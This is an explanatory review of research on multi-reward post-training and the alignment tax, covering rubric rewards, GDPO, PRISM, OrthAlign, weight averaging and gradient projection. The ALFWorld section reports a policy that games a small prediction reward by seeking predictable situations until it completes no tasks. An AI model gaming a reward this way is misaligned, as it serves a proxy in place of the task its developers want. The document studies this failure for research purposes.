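A user might want a persuasive letter of under 200 words that mentions a refund. A judge can assess whether the letter is persuasive, but a few lines of code can count words more reliably.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, build a reward from three scores. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, called a *rubric*, and a smaller model writes code to check any exact requirements. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. It also gives the answer a separate overall score out of 10. If $s_r$, $s_g$ and $s_c$ are the rubric score, the overall score and the share of code checks that the answer passes, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

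$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha\, s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

For prompts without exact requirements, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks during training, so the overall score matters most at the start.

They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the reward. IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions, and WritingBench tests writing. The RewardBench 2 column shows how well the reward itself, not the trained model, picks out better answers.

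| Reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The Skywork run is a small example of the alignment tax. Training with an ordinary reward model improved writing by 8.3 points but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. Adding code checks to the rubric and the overall score raised results on IFEval, which tests exact instructions, by 3.5 points without making writing worse. Results on IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, rose from 19.3 to 21.3. Both benchmarks check the same kinds of requirement as the code does, but with different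 prompts.

The overall score contributed much less. Adding it to the rubric raised the average over IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench from 47.2 to 47.8, and the standard deviations between repeated evaluations range from 0.2 to 1.0 points. For this model, a second measure of general quality seems to have helped little once the rubric was in place.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether training with all three scores reduced general ability. Qwen3-30B-A3B's results changed by less than a point on school maths, competition maths and the GPQA science questions. GLM-4.7-Flash improved on all three tests, including by 7.1 points on GPQA. However, neither model was also trained with a single signal, so a rubric alone might have been just as harmless.

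### Better scoring and better policies

The RewardBench 2 scores in the table don't predict training results very well. The overall score picks out good answers better than the rubric does (80.0 versus 77.0), yet training with the rubric produced a policy that writes better and follows instructions equally well. Combining the two raised the RewardBench 2 score 4.7 points above the better of them but hardly changed the trained policy's results. Code checks raised the score by only 0.4 points but gave the largest improvement in IFEval. The Skywork reward model scored 84.1 but produced the only policy that got worse at IFEval.

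One explanation is that such a benchmark averages over many kinds of prompt and uses other models' answers, while training depends on how the reward ranks the policy's own answers. An exact word-count check may decide few comparisons in a benchmark and still give the policy a clear training signal on every prompt with a word limit.

This matters for papers that combine signals inside the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a single network with two outputs. One output gives an overall reward and learns from ordinary comparisons. The other predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. If $f$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer, and $w$ and $W$ are the weights of the two outputs, training minimises

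$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w^\top (f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top f - \text{ratings}\big\|^2$$

Detailed ratings are expensive and comparisons are plentiful, so joint training is meant to let each kind of data improve a representation that both outputs share. It raised scores on the original RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, the overall output scored 71.0, against 64.2 for a reward model trained on comparisons alone. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of the detailed ratings scored 79.9 with joint training and 66.0 without. The abstract claims that a 7-billion-parameter model beats one ten times larger, but the scores are 89.0 and 88.8.

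Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the reward models guide a policy, which many such papers don't do. They scored the policy's outputs using a larger reward model as the gold reward, and took prompts from a different source than the smaller models' training data. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward kept rising under the joint version in both PPO and best-of-n selection, but fell in best-of-n under the strongest earlier method they compared. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the earlier methods no longer showed clear overoptimisation, but the joint version still reached higher gold rewards.

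A simpler hybrid, which trained the two reward models separately and combined their scores, had mixed results in the same experiments. In PPO the gold reward rose steadily, but in best-of-n selection the combination did worse than the ordinary reward model alone, because the model for detailed ratings had too little data and was often wrong. So an inaccurate second signal can make the chosen answers worse, even if it covers qualities that the first one misses.

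It is less clear that the joint model protects the individual qualities. The gold reward is a single number, and the reported results don't show whether the trained policies became more coherent or less verbose. Using the overall output alone also worked about as well as averaging it with the detailed ratings. When only the overall output is used, the policy trains on one ordinary reward, and the extra ratings only help make that reward more accurate.

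Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. It states that the average detailed rating $r_m$ of any answer satisfies $r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the overall reward and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They conclude that a high overall reward guarantees decent detailed ratings. However, the theorem assumes that the representation $f$ is bounded, which means that both rewards are bounded too. The inequality therefore holds for any $c$ if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the theorem guarantees little without evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small.

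Scoring results are the weakest guide to training when no policy has been trained, as in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025). The paper tested how well different signals predict which of two conversations left a user more satisfied. A judge that read the full transcript was right 70% of the time. A model that used only features of how the conversation unfolded, such as pauses, repetition and drift from the user's goal, was right 68% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

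They propose the combined score as a reward but tested it on existing conversations. In their data, satisfaction rose with the average duration of the assistant's turns, possibly because helpful answers tend to take longer. A policy trained on the score could learn to take longer without being more helpful, and the 80% figure does not show whether it would.

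## Why can combined signals still work against each other?

Training on two signals can go wrong even if each measures its intended quality well. GRPO's normalisation can erase differences between answers. A reward that is small or easy to earn can drive most of the updates. An update that improves one quality can undo progress on another. Sometimes no single answer is best on both qualities, and no training algorithm can change that.

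### What normalisation erases

The usual way to train on several rewards is to add them up and run GRPO on the total. For example, a group might have two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, with the first answer scoring 0 on both. If the other answer scores 1 on only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If it scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2, but dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1 again, so the extra reward doesn't change the update.

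An NVIDIA team, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead normalise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for answer $i$. A reward that both answers miss contributes nothing, so one success still gives advantages of −1 and +1, while two successes now give −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

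GDPO recovers less training signal than its paper suggests. In one of the paper's examples, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added.

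In larger groups, normalising each reward separately also changes how much each one counts. Suppose only one of 16 answers to a hard maths problem is correct, and it exceeds a length limit that eight of the wrong answers meet. The correct answer and the eight short wrong ones each earn one reward, so GRPO gives them equal advantages. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives the correct answer 2.87 and the short wrong ones 0.74, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a rare success. It also magnifies a rare failure, so if eight answers are correct and one of those is the only answer over the limit, GDPO gives that answer −2.87 and the short wrong ones −0.74.

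Liu and colleagues tested this pair of rewards on competition maths, giving one point for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The averages below cover AIME and four other maths benchmarks.

| Model | AIME before | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Average before | Average, GRPO | Average, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
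| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

GDPO beat GRPO on AIME with every model and also kept more answers within the length limit. But on the two larger models its average lead is under one point, and all three models still did worse on AIME than before training. Some of that loss may come from shortening the answers, since between 71% and 92% of the original AIME answers exceeded the limit. No run used the correctness reward alone, so the effect of shortening wasn't measured.

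GDPO also avoided a partial training collapse. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, and its longest answers became much longer again. With GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

The tool-calling experiment is more reliable because it averages five runs. Each response received a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and 0 or 1 for the required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GDPO achieved 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher and its correct formatting 0.6 points higher.

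A simpler remedy is to add the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes two successes count for more than one. In the tool-calling experiment, however, the smaller model trained this way got the format right 0% of the time. A likely reason is that the rewards differ in scale. In a group of four, format alone can produce an advantage of at most 0.75, while correctness can produce 4.5, so groups that differ only in format barely affect training unless their advantages are scaled up.

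GDPO's results are less clear with three rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that passes tests and meets a length limit, then added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points, and GDPO's lead over GRPO on this measure nearly disappeared.

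In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) extend the argument to image captions, where rewards can take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that GRPO on summed rewards can't distinguish answers with equal totals. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a developer who chooses a weighted sum has chosen to treat such answers as equally good. GDPO also produces ties, between answers in a group whose rewards have the same total after each reward is divided by its standard deviation within the group. This division changes the relative weights of the rewards, which then vary from group to group.

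### A small or easy reward can take over

In the maths experiment, both GRPO and GDPO earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a harder problem. On the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

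Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With equal weights, a short wrong answer had earned as much as a long correct one, so the objective did not favor the correct one. After the change, AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy reached only 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit. On this test, redefining the reward improved accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO had.

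A very small reward can still dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The models received 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. Because successes were rare, Wang added a reward at every step for predicting what the model would observe next. This reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so it could total at most 0.1 over a whole attempt.

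That is small next to 10 points, but when every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ mainly because of prediction. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so the coefficient of 0.1 then makes almost no difference. If one of four failed attempts earns 0.1 for its predictions and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 1.73, the same as if it alone had completed the task. The software Wang used made this worse by normalising over all the steps of all four attempts at once, which allows larger advantages. In groups where every attempt failed, they reached between 5 and 9 in size.

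The policy learned to seek out situations it could predict, which made success rarer and left more groups where only prediction mattered. At all three model sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training ended with perfect predictions and no completed tasks. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 0% or 1%. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room.

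| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Same, normalising each reward separately | 31.2% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the top few can't be ranked against each other, and neither can the bottom few. The collapse is far too large to be chance. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, prevented the collapse only when the prediction reward's contribution was also capped, and success still fell well below the baseline. It makes sense that normalisation alone didn't prevent the collapse, because dividing a tiny reward by its tiny standard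 deviation brings it up to full size.

Wang also replaced the prediction score with random noise of equal variance. Success dropped to 23.4%, but the policy didn't collapse, since it had no way to increase the reward it got from noise. So a magnified reward seems to be most dangerous when the policy can raise it without doing the task.

In both studies, dividing by the standard deviation magnified a small reward. This was useful for tool calling, where the small reward taught a format the developer wanted, and the model failed to learn that format without the division. In ALFWorld the small reward was for predictions that were only meant to help with the task, so magnifying it was harmful and leaving out the division rescued performance. A developer can check for this magnification before a long run by measuring how much each reward contributes to the variation in advantages, especially in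 groups where every answer fails on the main reward.

### Updates that undo each other

Rewards can also conflict when both have sensible sizes. Each reward has a gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise it fastest. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. A step along the first gradient alone raises the first reward by 1. A step along their sum raises each reward by only 0.4, because the gradients partly cancel each other.

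Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call the resulting loss the multi-reward alignment tax. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate *positive policy* for each reward. It also trains one *negative policy* to favour answers that do badly on any of the rewards. At each step of writing an answer, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities:

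$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set the importance of each reward, and a user can still change them after training. Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes bad answers less likely. This method extends the product of policies that Shi and colleagues used. To save memory, all the policies share one network and differ only in a short trained prefix placed after the prompt. Running them in parallel keeps the delay low, but with three rewards each token takes about four times the computation.

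In tests of tool calling, Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a correctness reward alone, then with a format reward too, then also with a length reward. As they added rewards, correctness hardly changed under PRISM but fell clearly under GDPO and under GRPO with the rewards multiplied. GRPO with the rewards summed kept its correctness but learned format and length much less well. In the main tool-calling comparison, though, PRISM and GDPO were almost tied, at 36.2% and 36.4% on one measure of accuracy and 53.5% and 52.1% on another.

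The alignment tax is easier to see on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Training rewarded correct answers and use of a required format.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Right answer | Right format | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 33.9% | 48.0% | 16.5% |
| GRPO, sum of rewards | 29.9% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| GRPO, product of rewards | 28.8% | 84.8% | 24.1% |
| GDPO | 29.9% | 85.9% | 26.8% |
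| PRISM | 31.9% | 88.2% | 28.6% |

Accuracy still fell with PRISM, but by about 2 points instead of 4. The evidence is thin, because guessing among the four options would score 25% and PRISM beat GDPO by only nine of 448 questions. On two smaller models, PRISM raised GPQA accuracy, though the older methods lowered it only slightly or not at all. The paper also overstates PRISM's overall lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It reports a lead of 8.0 points over the next best method, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match its component scores. Calculating that average as in the other rows reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

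It is also unclear how much of PRISM's advantage comes from separating the updates. All the positive policies still change a shared network, so their gradients can still conflict. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single one, tool-calling accuracy fell by less than two points and correct formatting by about one.

A similar conflict can begin earlier, inside a reward model that learns two qualities at once. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on an Anthropic dataset. A third learned only from comparisons about helpfulness, a third only from comparisons about harmlessness, and a third from both. Tanwar and Atanasova then measured *retention*, the share of test items answered correctly by at least one single-quality model that the mixed model also got right. Retention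 averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

These figures exaggerate the conflict, because two models have more chances to be right than one. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, retention would be 50%. A direct comparison shows less damage to helpfulness, with the helpful-only models averaging 51.3% accuracy across the 17 helpfulness tasks and the mixed models 50.3%.

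The mixed models lost most of the effect of harmlessness training. On Do Not Answer, a set of requests a model should refuse, the harmless-only models were right 89% of the time, but retention was only 33%. The harmless-only models also beat the mixed models, 74% to 21%, on a test that pairs a good answer with a tempting answer to a slightly different question. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as robustness, but it may only reflect a preference for less elaborate answers, since the harmless-only models scored just 16% on a standard comparison of answers where the helpful-only models scored 96%.

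To look for the cause, they identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmless-only models cut accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved it on helpfulness tasks. Nearly half the neurons in the two groups were the same, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from neurons that are active on any text, but another experiment gives stronger evidence. Copying the shared neurons' activity into the mixed models moved their scores in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from the helpful-only or the harmless-only models.

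This is good evidence of interference in these GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, but they are tiny by current standards. A developer can also avoid this particular conflict by training separate reward models, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF, though the policy would still have to learn both qualities in one network.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to protect the policy by giving each quality its own part of the weight space. They train with DPO on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. After the first stage, they use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weight changes into independent directions and ranks them by size. The next stage can only change the weights along directions that the first stage hardly used. Each new update is

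$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

where the columns of $\hat{U}$ are the permitted directions and $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the new loss. The method picks as many directions as it can without shifting the reward on the harmlessness prompts by more than a set tolerance.

| Model and training data | Harmless: DPO → OrthAlign | Helpful: DPO → OrthAlign | Truthful: DPO → OrthAlign |
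| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 → 87.3 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 67.0 → 66.6 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 → 91.3 | 72.9 → 68.8 | 66.5 → 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 27.1 → 78.0 | 72.9 → 75.5 | 66.6 → 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 → 88.1 | 73.2 → 67.1 | 66.0 → 65.3 |

The harmlessness gains are very large and appear in every row, which strongly suggests that later training was overwriting the earlier stage. With HelpSteer2, protecting that stage lowered helpfulness by 4 to 6 points. The same restriction also improved existing methods for combining objectives. For MODPO, harmlessness rose from 48.5% to 79.3% and helpfulness from 68.0% to 71.0%.

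Separating the directions doesn't remove every trade-off. When Lin and colleagues raised the number of permitted directions from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 93.8% to 81.3%. Their theorem is little reassurance because it assumes the safety score curves upwards or stays flat in every direction, which already means the permitted updates can't lower it. As with Young's geometric theory, directions that are safe at one point in training may stop being safe as the weights change.

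### Goals that favour different answers

Even an algorithm that solves all of these problems and finds the exact optimum can produce a policy that is poor on one quality, if the best answer for the combined reward isn't the best answer for that quality.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) analyses a policy trained with one set of weights $w$ on several criteria and later judged with different weights $w'$. As the KL penalty shrinks, the policy gives the top answer for $w$ almost every time. Its score under $w'$ therefore stays below the best available score by a fixed amount, unless the two sets of weights share their top answers. This result applies to the alignment tax when $w'$ puts all its weight on one quality, such as helpfulness. Under strong optimisation, a hybrid objective avoids losing helpfulness only if its top answer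 is also the most helpful one.

The medicine question shows how large this harm can be. With a weight of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.45 on safety, answer P, which gives full instructions without the dangers, has the highest total. For a user who puts a weight of only 0.3 on helpfulness, the totals are 0.39 for P, 0.50 for R, and 0.675 for the near-refusal Q. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, its average value to this user is 0.52. Training on the original weights with $\beta = 0.2$ lowers the average to 0.50, and training without a KL penalty lowers it to 0.39. A larger $\beta$ limits the harm, but it also limits the gain for anyone who agrees with the original weights.

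Gans compares the trained policy with an ideal system that learns the user's weights and then picks the best possible answer. Real systems can't search every answer, so the theorem overstates what a developer gives up in practice. The theorem also applies to one prompt at a time, and clarity and accuracy may conflict on very few prompts if most questions have an explanation that is both clear and accurate.

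In image captioning, training for usefulness can conflict with caption quality. Ye and colleagues tested CapRL, a model trained to write captions that help another model answer questions about the picture. It scored 12.6 points higher than its starting model on such questions but 16.6 points lower in head-to-head comparisons of caption quality, and its captions were three times as long. The researchers' own model, trained on correctness, coverage and good writing together, gained 30.2 points in those comparisons but only 5.0 on the questions, less than half of CapRL's gain.

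Another approach is to choose goals that conflict less. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first define a measure of conflict. They train a reward model on a whole dataset, train it further on just one quality, and record how much its accuracy drops on each of the other qualities. The *alignment dimension conflict* is the average of the squared drops, counting any improvement as zero. If there are two other qualities and accuracy drops by 3 points on one and 4 on the other, the score is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5.

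Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 85.0 on this measure, and UltraFeedback scored 67.2. The Hummer dataset scored 14.4, or 11.0 when training sampled more often from the qualities on which the reward model was doing worst. Because the measure squares the drops, it exaggerates the differences between datasets. The typical drops were about 9 points for Anthropic's data, 8 for UltraFeedback and 3 to 4 for Hummer.

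To build Hummer, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 name the qualities that distinguished 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. It named 37, and they used GPT-4 again to reduce these to six, chosen to conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. They then assigned each pair in the full dataset to the quality on which its two answers differed most.

Hummer lowers conflict partly by leaving out harmlessness, one of the qualities best known for causing it. That doesn't help a developer who needs a model to refuse dangerous requests. The safety results are still encouraging. Wu and colleagues further trained reward models on one quality at a time, then used them to train policies. On average, the share of the most harmful answers rose by 0.4 points with Hummer, 1.4 with UltraFeedback and 1.7 with Anthropic's data.

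### What an algorithm can and can't fix

A developer can tell a training failure from a conflict of goals by asking whether one answer could be best on every signal. On GPQA one could, since a correct answer can also have the right format. The accuracy lost there must therefore come from how the models were trained, from the training data or from chance, and a better algorithm might recover it. One answer can also be best for both accuracy and calibration, as it is under the reward that Damani and colleagues built from the Brier score.

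Whether accuracy and length conflict depends on the problem. A 4,000-token limit doesn't reduce accuracy on an easy question, but it rules out any solution that needs more tokens. GDPO can stop the length reward from crowding out correctness, but it can't make every solution fit. The developer has to decide whether some long answers are acceptable, as the conditional length reward in effect allows.

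If P, Q and R are the only candidate answers to the medicine question, none of the algorithms here can find one that is both the most helpful and the safest. A more capable model might write a fourth answer that gives full instructions and explains every danger, scoring 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety. That answer would be at least as good as the others on both qualities, so the conflict would disappear for this prompt without any change to the signals. However, if a user asks for working instructions for a poison, a more helpful answer is also more dangerous, and the developer has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

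## Can the tax be reduced without changing the reward?

A developer can also keep the single reward and protect the model's existing abilities by limiting how training changes the weights. A hybrid objective that beats plain single-reward training may still be a poor choice if one of these simpler remedies works as well. Early attempts have had mixed results. Mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training left some losses in place, and the term Yuan added to keep the probability of chosen answers high did not prevent the damage to routing.

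### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues compared a wide range of remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to imitate chat dialogues, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then learned to imitate the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

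The remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the output probabilities, and LoRA, which limits each weight update to a small number of directions. All of them reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. The useful comparison is therefore how much ability each method keeps at a given reward, and on that measure the simplest method beat nearly all the others. It averages the weights from before preference training, $\theta_0$, with the weights from after it, $\theta$:

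$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Rewarded soups also average weights, but from models trained on different rewards. This method uses only one reward, and the developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$. By the formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change from training, but the rewards they plot for settings near 0.2 are close to the fully trained model's. So 0.2 is probably the share of the older weights.

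Averaging also compared well with two standard remedies. Mixing pretraining text into training preserved more reading ability than averaging, but less translation and common-sense ability. The largest mix contained about 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of preference data but only 0.13% of the model's original training data, so it may not have covered many of the model's abilities. With PPO, averaging preserved more reading ability at a given reward than KL penalties between 0.05 and 0.2, and weaker penalties made training collapse.

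Why would a mixture of two models be better than a model from halfway through training? Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple classifier. Each model relies on $n$ features of its input, $n_o$ of which both models use, and each feature fails with probability $p$. If the two models' tasks have the same set of possible labels, averaging helps more than it would if the tasks had no labels in common. The difference is

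$$F\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right) - F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where $F$ is an increasing function. If the models have no features in common, the first term is what one model would get with twice as many features. If they use exactly the same features, the difference is zero. Averaging therefore helps most when two models solve similar problems in different ways, because their features are less likely to fail together.

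A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but if the explanation carries over, averaging should help most in the early layers. These layers handle basic properties of words, which matter for both translation and scoring well with a reward model. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and reading comprehension, so at least some of the tax could be avoided without giving up any reward.

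Their layer-by-layer version, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each of three blocks its own averaging ratio. It fixes the average of the three ratios, then chooses the values that make the averaged model most likely to reproduce about 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained policy. It needs no data from the tasks it is meant to protect. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

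They also applied the method to two public chat models trained with DPO, the first built on Mistral-7B and the second on Gemma-7B. The win rate is measured against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With layer-by-layer averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
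| With layer-by-layer averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose, mostly by around a point or less. Without the scores from before DPO, we can't tell how much of the tax the averaging recovered. Lin and colleagues say the method doesn't eliminate the tax.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) later tested averaging on newer models and measured its effect on calibration. It averaged pretrained models with their released chat versions, so its results cover all training after pretraining, not just preference training. For Gemma-3-12B, that training lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. The best averaged model was more than four points more accurate than the chat model and at least 1.4 points more accurate than the pretrained model. The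 gains were larger for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models than for smaller ones.

On the GPQA science questions, a merge of Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.0%, against 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the chat model. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with the chat model's 0.320. The accuracy gain over the pretrained model is about seven questions, and choosing the best of several merges by their test scores tends to exaggerate such gains. That selection effect is much too small to explain the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues used a hybrid objective with a second reward to fix poor calibration, but merging may fix much of it without changing the reward.

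But averaging also undoes some of the training the developer wanted. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rose as the merged model moved closer to the pretrained model. They recommend full safety tests before anyone uses a merged model.

### Removing part of each update

Averaging partly undoes every change, whether harmful or useful. Gradient projection tries to remove only the harmful part of each update before it changes the weights.

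Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the next safety update is $s = (1, 0)$, the direction that improves safety fastest.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small sample of general tasks, where a higher loss means worse performance, and scale it to length 1. Say the result is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$.
2. Multiply matching coordinates of $s$ and $u$ and add them up. This gives 0.6, the part of the safety update that lies along $u$ and would make general performance worse.
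3. Subtract that part: $s - 0.6u = (0.64, -0.48)$.

The new update is at right angles to $u$, so a small step along it leaves the general loss unchanged. It still makes 64% of the original progress on safety. Lengthening the step to its original size raises that to 80%, which matches Young's formula for a tax rate of 0.36.

With several protected directions $u_1, \ldots, u_m$, all at right angles to one another, the update becomes

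$$\tilde{s} = s - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (s \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Protecting two directions in a two-weight model would leave no direction for the update. Real models have billions of weights, so many directions usually remain. The projection also removes overlap that would have been beneficial. If $u$ pointed the opposite way, the safety update would have improved general performance, but the projection would give the same result and lose that improvement.

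### Protecting a sample of abilities

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* calls its version orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). The method estimates two directions, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 examples about truthfulness, and recomputes them every five steps during DPO. The paper's experiments trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are below, and higher is better in every column. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, AdvGLUE measures performance on language tasks with misleading changes to the text, and SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions.

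| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | AdvGLUE | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 3.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 1.6 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 74.9 | 3.5 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 3.0 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all of the 12-point loss in following exact instructions and about half the loss on AdvGLUE, while keeping the model about as safe. Weight averaging and mixing general data into training recovered some ability but lost much of the safety gain. This doesn't contradict the earlier averaging results, because each one here comes from a single mixture of weights rather than the whole range.

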